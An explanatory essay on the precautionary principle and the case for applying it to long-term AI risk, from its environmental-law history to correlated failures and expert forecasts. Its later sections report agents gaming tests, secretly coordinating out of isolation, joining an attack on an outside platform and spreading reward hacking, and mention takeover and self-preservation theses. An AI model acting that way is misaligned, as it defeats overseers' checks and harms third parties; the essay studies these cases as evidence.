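# The precautionary principle and the long-term risks of AI

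## What the precautionary principle says

The precautionary principle is a rule for making decisions about activities that might cause serious harm, before scientists have established whether they will. Under its mildest form, a lack of proof is not a reason to delay protective measures. Stronger forms require protective measures and make whoever wants to go ahead show that the activity is safe. The principle began in environmental law and spread to public health and consumer safety. Since about 2018, some lawyers, philosophers and campaigners have applied it to artificial intelligence.

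The reasoning is familiar from private life. A smoker who quit before researchers had settled that cigarettes cause lung cancer acted sensibly on incomplete evidence, since quitting had little downside and waiting for the final study might have been fatal. Governments have a poorer record of acting on early evidence. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust consisted of sharp, glass-like particles and injured people where it hung in the air of a workroom. The British government did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies on such hazards, begins with those two dates. The delay over asbestos was unusually long, but *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws the cases together, reports that the gap between spotting a problem and acting on it is usually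 many years or decades.

### From West Germany to Wingspread

The legal idea dates from around 1970. Under Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969, authorities could require protective measures or ban an activity if the risk was not too remote, without having to show that the activity would have a given effect, according to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*. West Germany followed with a clean air act that upheld the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly the principle of taking care in advance, which is translated into English as "precautionary principle". During the 1970s, West German governments applied it as part of their response to acid rain and the pollution of the North Sea.

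The principle's first major international use also concerned the North Sea. In November 1987 ministers from eight European countries and a member of the European Commission met in London and agreed the International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea's *Ministerial Declaration* (1987). They accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". They still required some reason to expect damage. Where there was one, they aimed to cut the total quantity of persistent, toxic and accumulating substances reaching the sea through rivers and estuaries by about half between 1985 and 1995.

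The same ministers set a much stricter rule for dumping. From January 1989, nobody was to dump material in the North Sea unless there was no practical alternative on land and the competent international bodies had been shown that the material posed no risk to the marine environment. The document therefore included a mild version of the principle and a very demanding one, a few pages apart. The ministers who signed it evidently did not think they had to apply the same strength of precaution to everything.

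Most people now cite the wording in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It calls for states to apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities". If there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as an excuse to delay cost-effective measures that would protect the environment. The European Union put the principle into its founding treaties the same year.

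Principle 15 demands less than it seems to. In *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, the philosophers Turner and Hartzell (2004) observe that it rules out only scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. A government that ignores a hazard and cites a tight budget has fully complied. Turner and Hartzell suppose that the drafters were thinking of sceptics about global warming who wanted to delay regulation until all the evidence was in. The wording works well enough against those sceptics.

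Campaigners wanted a stronger principle than the one agreed at Rio. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network, an American organisation, gathered 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators at the Wingspread conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. They complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave injured people to prove what harmed them. The network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains the full text of their statement. Rio had ruled out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, while the Wingspread statement makes precaution a duty. It says that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, precautionary measures should follow "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It puts the burden of proof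 on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It also calls for an open and democratic process that includes the people at risk and examines every alternative, including not going ahead.

### Weak, strong and super-strong versions

No official text settles which of these is *the* principle. The OECD reports that scholars have counted at least 19 definitions. Most fall along a scale from weak to super-strong, and three points on it are enough to follow the argument about AI. Rio is the standard example of the weak version and Wingspread of the strong one. The usual example of the super-strong version is the environmentalist Brent Blackwelder's 2002 formulation, under which nobody may carry on a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

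| Version | What triggers it | Does cost count? | Who bears the burden of proof? | What proof is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio) | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Yes, only cost-effective measures qualify | No rule | Less than full certainty is enough for protective action; no further standard |
| Strong (Wingspread) | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment | No mention of cost | The proponent of the activity | No standard |
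| Super-strong (Blackwelder) | A risk of significant damage whose nature or likelihood is uncertain | No | The proponent of the activity | Scientific evidence that the damage will not occur |

The meaning of several of these entries is disputed. "Cost-effective" in the Rio text could mean that a measure's benefits exceed its costs, or only that it is the cheapest way to reach a goal already set. A very expensive measure can be the cheapest way to reach a goal even if its costs exceed its benefits.

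The strong version is also ambiguous, because "should" could mean that precaution is an absolute moral duty or that it is desirable but must be balanced against a government's other obligations. When the Science and Environmental Health Network presented the statement, however, it wrote that those responsible for an activity must "vouch for its harmlessness". This requirement is close to the super-strong version and goes well beyond the text that the participants agreed on.

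The versions differ most in practice in the proof they require. Each has to set how much evidence of danger justifies a restriction and how much evidence of safety lifts it, and the two standards need not match. The European Environment Agency describes a Swedish chemicals law of 1973 under which regulators could act on a scientific suspicion of risk, while manufacturers had to show safety beyond reasonable doubt. The agency places two other levels of proof between those: "reasonable grounds for concern", which is the European Commission's test for precaution, and the "balance of evidence", which the UN's climate panel used in 1995 and 2001.

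Taken literally, the super-strong version requires more proof than any standard on that scale. One translation of the criminal standard into numbers puts it above 99 per cent but below 100. Evidence that damage *will not* occur would have to reach 100, which no experiment on a new chemical or computer program can achieve. A regulator who applied the wording literally would not approve anything that left any doubt. In practice, anyone who defends this version must have a lower threshold in mind, and the interesting question is where they set that threshold.

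### Manson's three parts

The philosopher Neil Manson offers a more useful way to compare versions in his 2002 paper *Formulating the Precautionary Principle*, which Turner and Hartzell take as their starting point. He argues that every version has the same three-part structure. A *damage condition* specifies the harmful effect that an activity might have. A *knowledge condition* specifies how much anyone must know about the causal link between the activity and the harm. A *remedy* specifies what to do if the activity meets both conditions. Versions differ in how they specify these parts.

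What the principle requires depends heavily on how its conditions are specified, as a version that Manson called the catastrophe principle shows. In this version, the damage is catastrophic, and the knowledge condition is met if, for all anyone knows, the activity could lead to it. Almost any activity meets that condition, so the principle requires the remedy for almost anything. Manson's objection borrows from a standard reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible penalty for unbelief is infinite. The reply is that, for all anyone knows, there is a God who punishes people for believing on such grounds. In the same way, the precaution itself could, for all anyone knows, lead to catastrophe, and the catastrophe principle would then forbid the precaution it had required.

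The obvious fix is to require some evidence, but Turner and Hartzell think this also creates a problem. The more evidence the knowledge condition requires, the less the principle applies to uncertain cases, which were the reason for having it. They doubt that any version avoids both problems. They may be too pessimistic, since courts and regulators routinely use intermediate thresholds (the Swedish law had two). Still, a defender of precaution needs to specify a threshold and justify it.

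The remedy needs as much care as the conditions. Turner and Hartzell separate four things that people lump together as "precautionary measures":

- abstinence, which means not doing the activity;
- prevention, which makes the harm less likely;
- mitigation, which reduces the amount of harm while the activity continues;
- amelioration, which repairs damage afterwards, through a system that somebody has set up beforehand.

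They add that choosing the most effective of these measures is difficult because it requires some understanding of how the harm would occur, and the principle applies precisely when that understanding is poor.

The argument about AI depends on how people define each of Manson's three parts, so two people who endorse "the precautionary principle for AI" can still disagree about almost everything it requires. The damage might be human extinction or the failure of services that millions of people rely on. The knowledge might be a coherent story about what could go wrong or measurements from a laboratory. The remedy might be a test before release or a permanent ban.

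### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

"Uncertainty" covers several states of knowledge, and the case for precaution is stronger in some than in others. Under *risk*, as decision theorists use the term, we can list the possible outcomes and assign probabilities to them. Under *deep uncertainty*, also called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, we can list the outcomes but have no well-founded probabilities for them. Under *ignorance*, we cannot even list all the outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* makes the same distinctions but calls deep uncertainty simply "uncertainty".

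The last chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* gives examples of risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance. Asbestos has been a case of risk since 1965, because researchers know which diseases it causes and roughly how often. Antibiotics in animal feed have been a case of deep uncertainty since 1969. People knew that bacteria could become resistant and the drugs could stop working in humans, but nobody could reliably quantify the danger. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common industrial gases, are the example of ignorance. They were chemically inert and less hazardous, by ordinary standards, than the substances they replaced, and nobody had considered that they might destroy the ozone layer until 1974, when scientists first proposed a mechanism by which such gases could do so.

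These labels describe what people know at a given date, so a hazard can move from one to another. In the agency's table, mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, counts as ignorance before 1959 and as a known risk from 1965.

When the probabilities of outcomes are known, the ordinary method is to multiply each outcome's value by its probability and compare the totals. The precautionary principle is one proposal for what to do when they aren't known, though people dispute whether it applies only then. According to the OECD, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science held in 2005 that the principle was meant neither for harms that experts can quantify, which ordinary risk management should deal with, nor for imaginary ones. Rio's wording is broader, because "lack of full scientific certainty" also describes cases in which experts have a probability estimate but it is unreliable.

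Under ignorance, nobody can write a damage condition, because nobody has thought of the harm. The European Environment Agency suggests watching for general warning signs instead. Chemists knew from the start that CFCs were new to nature, lasted a long time and would spread everywhere. Those properties gave no sign of damage to the ozone layer, but they meant that any harm would be worldwide and take many years to put right.

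### The argument about AI

The principle entered the AI debate more as a proposal about who should make decisions than as a warning of catastrophe. *We need a precautionary approach to AI* (Kuziemski, 2018) began with how poor the evidence was. Forecasts of AI's effects ran from minor disruption in the job market to human extinction, and estimates of jobs lost worldwide ranged from 1.8 million to 2 billion. Kuziemski gave three reasons for precaution: it would give weaker voices a say in a debate that corporate interests dominated, shift responsibility to the makers of algorithms, and force companies and governments to look at neglected matters such as environmental impact. Kuziemski cited the Rio Declaration as the authority, but the shift of responsibility to makers comes from the Wingspread tradition and is not in Rio. Opponents soon answered with an "innovation principle", under which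 new technology should go ahead unless someone makes a strong case against it.

By 2023 the emphasis had moved to catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The letter does not use the phrase "precautionary principle", but it applies a strong version of the principle and adds a standard of proof. It says that developers should build powerful systems only once there is well-justified confidence that the risks are manageable, and that shared safety protocols should make those systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A September 2025 statement from the institute went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific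 consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably.

Behind these appeals there is an argument with a fairly simple shape. It concerns *long-term risk*, meaning the possibility of severe harm from AI that has not yet occurred and may come from systems more capable, or more widely relied on, than today's. In numbered form it runs:

1. AI raises the intensity and the scale of harm. Intensity is how severe a harm is for each person or institution it reaches. Scale is how many people, places or institutions one cause of harm reaches, and how fast.
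2. The long-term risks of AI are uncertain but plausible.
3. Some of the harm would be irreversible: nobody could undo it, or only at a cost out of all proportion to the cost of preventing it.
4. Therefore, protective measures should not wait for proof.

The argument relies on the weak version of the principle to get from the three premises to its conclusion, so the conclusion is modest and leaves open which measures to take and how much they may cost. Anyone who wants developers to prove a model safe before they train it, as the signatories of the 2023 letter did, needs a further argument for putting the burden of proof on developers.

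## The claim that AI makes harm more intense and more widespread

The argument's first premise is that AI increases both the intensity and the scale of harm, though one can increase without the other. A medical chatbot that recommends a fatal dose severely harms one patient, while a news feed that misinforms a hundred million people about something trivial harms each of them only slightly. The premise holds only if AI makes harm more intense or more widespread than it would have been with the people and software that AI replaces.

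In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt borrows the term "black swan" from Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, who uses it for an extreme event that is hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. An algorithmic black swan is an extreme harm to society caused by the widespread adoption of unsafe AI. Kolt suggests that this could happen if flaws in a general-purpose model spread to everything built on it, if criminals and terrorists copy powerful systems, or if heavy use slowly damages social and political institutions. Kolt criticised drafts of the EU's AI Act for addressing harm to individual consumers but largely missing these dangers, although the final Act includes a legal category of "systemic risk".

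The name is slightly misleading, because Kolt's examples, such as an attack through AI systems that control aviation, are harms that people can describe in advance. They are therefore cases of deep uncertainty, not ignorance. This helps the argument for precaution, because a damage condition can cover them.

### One flaw in many places

Adapting an existing model usually costs less than building a new one, so many products run on the same few models. A defect in one of those models is then a defect in every product built on it. Software had this problem before AI. Kolt gives the example of a single vulnerability in a widely used software framework, which attackers exploited in 2017 to obtain the financial records of 143 million consumers. AI extends the problem to decisions in lending, hiring and medicine that many people used to make separately, each making their own mistakes.

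Suppose a thousand institutions each serve 1,000 people, and each relies on an AI system with a 1% chance per year of a failure that harms all its users. If the systems fail independently, we should expect 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 failures a year, which harm 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 people. Now suppose that all the institutions use one model with the same 1% chance of failure, so a failure hits all of them at once. The expected number of people harmed each year is still 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, but the harm now comes all at once, to a million people, in about one year out of 100.

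| In any one year | Independent systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number harmed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Usual outcome | 4,000 to 17,000 people harmed | Nobody harmed |
| Chance that nobody is harmed | About 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance of more than 30 failures | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all million people are harmed | 1 in 10 to the power of 2,000 | 1 in 100 |

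The two arrangements produce the same number of failures on average, but the difference between them matters for two reasons. First, if ten hospitals fail, the other 990 can take their patients, but if all 1,000 fail, the patients have nowhere to go. The same failure then hurts each patient more, so scale can raise intensity. Second, independent systems produce about ten failures a year for people to learn from. The shared model has a 60% chance of running for fifty years without any, and its users could easily take that record as proof of safety.

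*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) bases its whole account of precaution on this difference, separating harm that stays local from harm that spreads through a system and causes irreversible damage. When many independent things go wrong, the central limit theorem applies, so the variations mostly cancel and the total stays close to its average. The distribution has "thin tails", meaning that extreme totals are vanishingly rare. For instance, a single day will practically never account for 99% of a year's heart attacks. When the parts depend on one another, the theorem no longer applies, and one event can outweigh all the others combined. In the example above, the standard deviation of the yearly number of people harmed is about 3,100 with independent systems and about 99,500 with the shared model.

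Taleb and colleagues use the financial crash of 2008 as their case study. Firms had become increasingly dependent on one another, but the data from the 1980s onwards looked so stable that economists called the period "the great moderation". Anyone who relied on those data missed the danger. Taleb and colleagues conclude that analysts should study how a system is connected, which they can do without knowing what shock will come. This is useful for AI because a regulator can find out how many hospitals use the same model long before anyone finds a flaw in it.

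They also reserve the precautionary principle for harm that is systemic and could end in total, irreversible ruin, such as human extinction, and leave everything else to ordinary risk management. The shared model in the example doesn't meet that standard, because its failure harms a million people but doesn't spread further. For a shared flaw to cause ruin, the harm would have to spread beyond the model's own users.

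According to the summary in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because the failures coincide. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) goes further, claiming that if institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated. That is an extreme case, because institutions give a model different data, instructions and safeguards, and some of them will escape a given flaw. But the danger remains even when systems differ considerably. If only a tenth of each system's 1% annual risk came from a flaw common to all of them, there would still be roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of a failure that harms a million people.

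Buying AI from different companies may protect against shared weaknesses less than it seems to. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points out that competing models share much of their training data, have nearly identical designs, and are often trained on one another's outputs (distillation), which can pass on a larger model's weaknesses. Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, reports a warning from researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that AI losses can be correlated even among clients who use different providers.

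The correlation is hard to measure because two models may agree simply because they both answered an easy question correctly. A researcher therefore has to decide how much agreement to expect from independent models before calling the rest excessive. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the result depends on that choice, and on which models and questions the researcher includes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that using a single algorithm across a whole field is less of a problem than critics suppose, and that a quick analogy with crop failure proves little. However, it examines objections about exclusion, people's agency and the loss of information, not the simultaneous failure of services that people need, so its argument largely doesn't apply to the worked example.

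A better argument for sharing is that, as Kolt notes, the big developers employ dedicated safety teams, while the organisations that use their models often can't evaluate them. Suppose testing by these teams cuts the shared model's yearly failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. Expected harm falls from 10,000 people a year to 1,000, but there is still a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of harming a million people at once. Whether sharing is worth that risk depends on how much worse a simultaneous disaster is than the same injuries spread over many years and places.

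### Expert skill at a low price

AI can also give people who mean harm abilities that used to take years of training. Kolt cites machine-learning models for drug discovery that researchers adapted to design 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours. The number of people who could misuse such tools may grow quickly, because copying an AI system can be as simple as copying its files, which isn't possible with physical equipment such as a centrifuge.

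Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that someone with a design for a biological weapon is still far from having the weapon. An attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that nobody has written down, and governments can intervene at each of those steps. Cyberattacks have fewer such barriers, since an attacker may be able to do the whole task on a computer.

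By making skills easier to acquire, AI increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, and so the probability of one. This doesn't fit the definition of intensity very well, because a nerve agent is no deadlier when a computer designed it. Harm becomes more intense only in comparison with what the same attacker could have done without AI. The higher probability is a serious reason for concern, but a defender of precaution should present it as a claim about likelihood, which needs evidence about how many people want to carry out such attacks and what stops them now.

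### Action faster than human correction

A flaw does less damage if someone notices it and switches the system off. AI systems can act so fast that this is difficult, particularly when many work at once. The main evidence comes from 2026 and concerns *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little human direction.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents. It meant them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The test's designers had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and the attack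 grew mainly out of attempts to learn how the test's scoring worked.

The episode developed quickly. An agent sent the first message on the evening of July 8, and more than 50 agents were taking part within a few hours. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had a general method of cheating within four hours. The attack began on July 11, and hundreds of agents joined within hours. Activity fell from July 12 as many of the runs ended. METR does not know why so many ended then, so the episode does not show how fast people can stop such activity.

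Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, and the agreed scope excluded the extent of the break-in and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The inquiry is good evidence about the agents' speed and coordination, but it doesn't estimate the damage.

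The incident bears directly on the worked example because the test's designers had wrongly treated each run as separate, which is the assumption behind the column for independent systems. However, the Cooperative AI Foundation warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have brought together agents that were already misbehaving and made them more effective, without leading any others to misbehave.

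For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models and registered the predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong. Every correct solution failed that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

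Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's work, which labelled a solution "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

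Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated reached 30% after three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The harm spread from one agent to the next, beyond any flaw that all of them had from the start. Taleb and colleagues regard harm that spreads in this way as the dangerous kind.

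Some of the results point the other way. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5, the study's only Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Mixing models might therefore slow the spread, although Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. About four fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results show that cheating can spread between agents that rarely cheat alone, but not how often this would happen in a hospital or a bank.

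The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case at Google DeepMind, this time without a planted cheater. One of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs discovered how to get false proofs past the checker, and the trick spread to the others through a library of accepted proofs. The group then "solved" its 34 remaining problems in 27 minutes, according to the technology site tbreak. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the fakes, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no means of stopping the cheating.

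### Dependence that builds up

The mechanisms described so far produce sudden failures, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that a catastrophe could also develop slowly. The paper defines existential risk in the usual way, as the possibility of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover. A *decisive* risk is the possibility that one abrupt event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, would have that result. An *accumulative* risk is the possibility that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until an event it could once have withstood triggers a collapse.

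The process has four stages. First, a small disturbance occurs, such as a software bug or a trading error. It then spreads through connections between systems. Systems that build on one another's flawed output amplify it, and feedback can send it round again. Finally, the whole network passes a threshold and changes abruptly. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights make one another worse, though none would end civilisation on its own.

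The story is a thought experiment, which shows that such a collapse is conceivable but not that it is likely. Finance provides better support. *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a commentary by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, uses financial crises as the model for accumulative risk. For decades, banks held less and less cash in reserve. The usual safeguard of learning from minor accidents failed because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures never became alarming enough to bring in stricter rules. The system still withstood shocks until reserves fell too low.

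Accumulative risk creates a problem for the precautionary principle, one that Vredenburgh takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. One more hospital that adopts an AI system adds almost nothing to the danger. If a regulator applies the principle to each decision separately, none of them meets the damage condition, and the benefits outweigh the risk every time. If the regulator considers all the decisions together, the principle may well call for caution. The principle includes no rule for choosing between these approaches, so anyone who relies on accumulative risk has to specify what the principle applies to, as well as how much evidence it needs.

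### Benefits and defences also scale

Whatever spreads AI's harms also spreads its benefits. A shared model that improves diagnosis can improve it at a thousand hospitals in the same week, and a security fix can reach them all as fast as an attack can. It is therefore unclear why the harms should count for more.

Harm that strikes many people at once deserves extra weight where people depend on their neighbours to recover, as in health care, banking or electricity. People who suffer a local failure rely on help from others who haven't, and a failure everywhere removes that help. Nothing comparable happens with benefits, since a patient doesn't gain more from a good diagnosis because everyone else got one on the same day. Where people don't need their neighbours to recover, simultaneous harm deserves little or no extra weight. If a million people each gain as much as another million lose,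 and each person is considered separately, the losses don't count for more because they are shared.

The objection is stronger when it comes to defence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often favours defenders, who can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker does. Their later essay adds that automated tools have been better than unaided humans at finding software flaws for years, and that these tools became a core part of defence even though anyone could download them. But they concede that early internet attacks completely upset the balance between attack and defence for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

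Vaid's experiments offer a small, direct test of whether defence keeps up. When agents saw one cheat that the record had not labelled, 61 of 80 cheated. A warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. When the record had already accepted the cheat, however, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Fast defence thus weakens the case from speed considerably, but only where somebody has set it up beforehand, which takes money and planning.

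### Capability, power and slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic objection is that an AI system's *capability* (what it can do) is different from its *power* (its ability to change its surroundings). A very capable system with no access to money, machinery or networks can't do much harm. People decide what access to give it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to extend that access slowly, because a system has to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. A system that interprets commands too literally will fail early.

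Some historical evidence supports the view that AI will be adopted slowly. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Self-driving cars took more than two decades of development, since each stage had to be safe enough to justify the next. In April 2025, "AI as Normal Technology" reported no known case of rapid AI adoption in tasks with serious consequences, even where no regulation stood in the way. Slow adoption matters a great deal for the worked example because it assumes that a thousand institutions already depend on the model.

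But slow adoption doesn't affect each mechanism equally. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so their argument about misuse relies on defence alone. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test at OpenAI, before any hospital or bank had adopted the agents involved. OpenAI had not given the agents the power to attack an outside company. They gained it by working together, and METR found that the group reached goals that no agent could have reached alone.

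Vaid's results also seem to weaken the case for trusting AI systems in stages. A model that cheats 7% of the time alone might pass its early trials, then cheat 94% of the time once its teammates do. Developers can test agents in groups, as Vaid recommends, but a good record in isolated tests is now weak evidence of how a system will behave among others.

Slow adoption delays the harm from shared flaws but does not remove the flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data. They disagree about the remedy, because they see the concentration of power as the deeper problem and prefer decentralisation and resilience, the capacity to absorb harm, to restrictions on AI. They agree with Kasirzadeh that gradual, systemic harms deserve more attention than a sudden takeover, though they think these gradual harms are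 unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Slow adoption helps against a danger that builds up slowly only if people use the extra time to watch for it, which they failed to do before the 2008 financial crisis.

The premise therefore holds better for scale than for intensity. The argument about shared flaws withstands both objections wherever many institutions rely on a few similar models. The argument about speed does too, and it has direct evidence, although that evidence comes from tests rather than essential services. The concern that AI makes skills easier to obtain is real for cyberattacks but weaker where attackers still need laboratories and materials. Gradual dependence on AI is plausible, but the best evidence for it comes from banks rather than AI. None of this shows that AI worsens the worst injury a single victim can suffer. Where intensity does rise, it is mostly because a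 failure has reached so many places at once that nobody is left to help.

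## How uncertain the long-term risks are, and how plausible a threat must be

The second premise of the argument is that the long-term risks of AI are uncertain but plausible. It fails if experts can calculate the risks reliably or if the risks are merely imaginable, so a defender of precaution has to show that the evidence falls between these extremes and say how much evidence makes a risk plausible.

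### What nobody knows yet

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) breaks the case for existential risk into three claims. The first two are that people can build a machine vastly better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world, and that they can do it fairly soon. The third is that unless people make sure the machine's goals match human ones, it may pursue other goals at humanity's expense.

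Häggström considers the timing much more open to debate than the possibility. The timing depends heavily on when AI systems become better than people at AI research, because each generation could then help build the next. He cites METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, has grown exponentially. But nobody knows how long this growth will continue, or whether systems that are good at well-defined tasks will also be able to outwit a government.

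The claim about goals relies partly on two theoretical arguments. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine could have a pointless or terrible goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that almost any final goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Both concern systems that pursue goals consistently, and it is unclear how closely future AI will fit that description.

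The third unknown is whether safeguards will hold. Developers test models before release, but they can't try every situation in which a model will be used. Häggström notes that users have kept discovering new abilities in leading models for months after their release.

These unknowns compound. Suppose that catastrophe requires very capable systems, harmful goals and failed safeguards. An expert who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. An expert who gives each step 10% puts it at 0.1%, which is 125 times lower, though neither expert's estimate for any single step is outlandish. As this would lead us to expect, forecasts of catastrophe vary enormously.

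### What experts forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026. The institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting short-range events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the experts on its panel. Among other questions, the institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall figures as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

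Experts' estimates of the risk depend heavily on how fast AI improves. If progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the risk at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, those figures rise to 5% and 10%. In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

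They thought a smaller disaster quite likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher estimates for catastrophe. They come from a Delphi study run in late 2025, in which experts answered anonymously over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. The 272 participants estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, judging only those within their expertise. Assuming governments and companies add no new safeguards, the average estimate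 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24. It was highest for dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The interval reflects uncertainty about the average, not how widely individual experts disagreed. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the average for that risk fell to 12%.

| Who answered | Outcome they judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|
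| AI experts on a standing panel, May–June 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years because of AI | Median 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society, by 2030 | Mean 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
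| 32 AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction because of AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| 89 superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction because of AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |

The definitions explain much of the gap between the two recent studies. Saeri and colleagues treat $100 billion in damage, which a single bad hurricane can cause, as equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 a death. In its question about smaller disasters, the Forecasting Research Institute equates the same sum with 50 deaths, or $2 billion a death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that small changes to them could move a risk above or below 10%.

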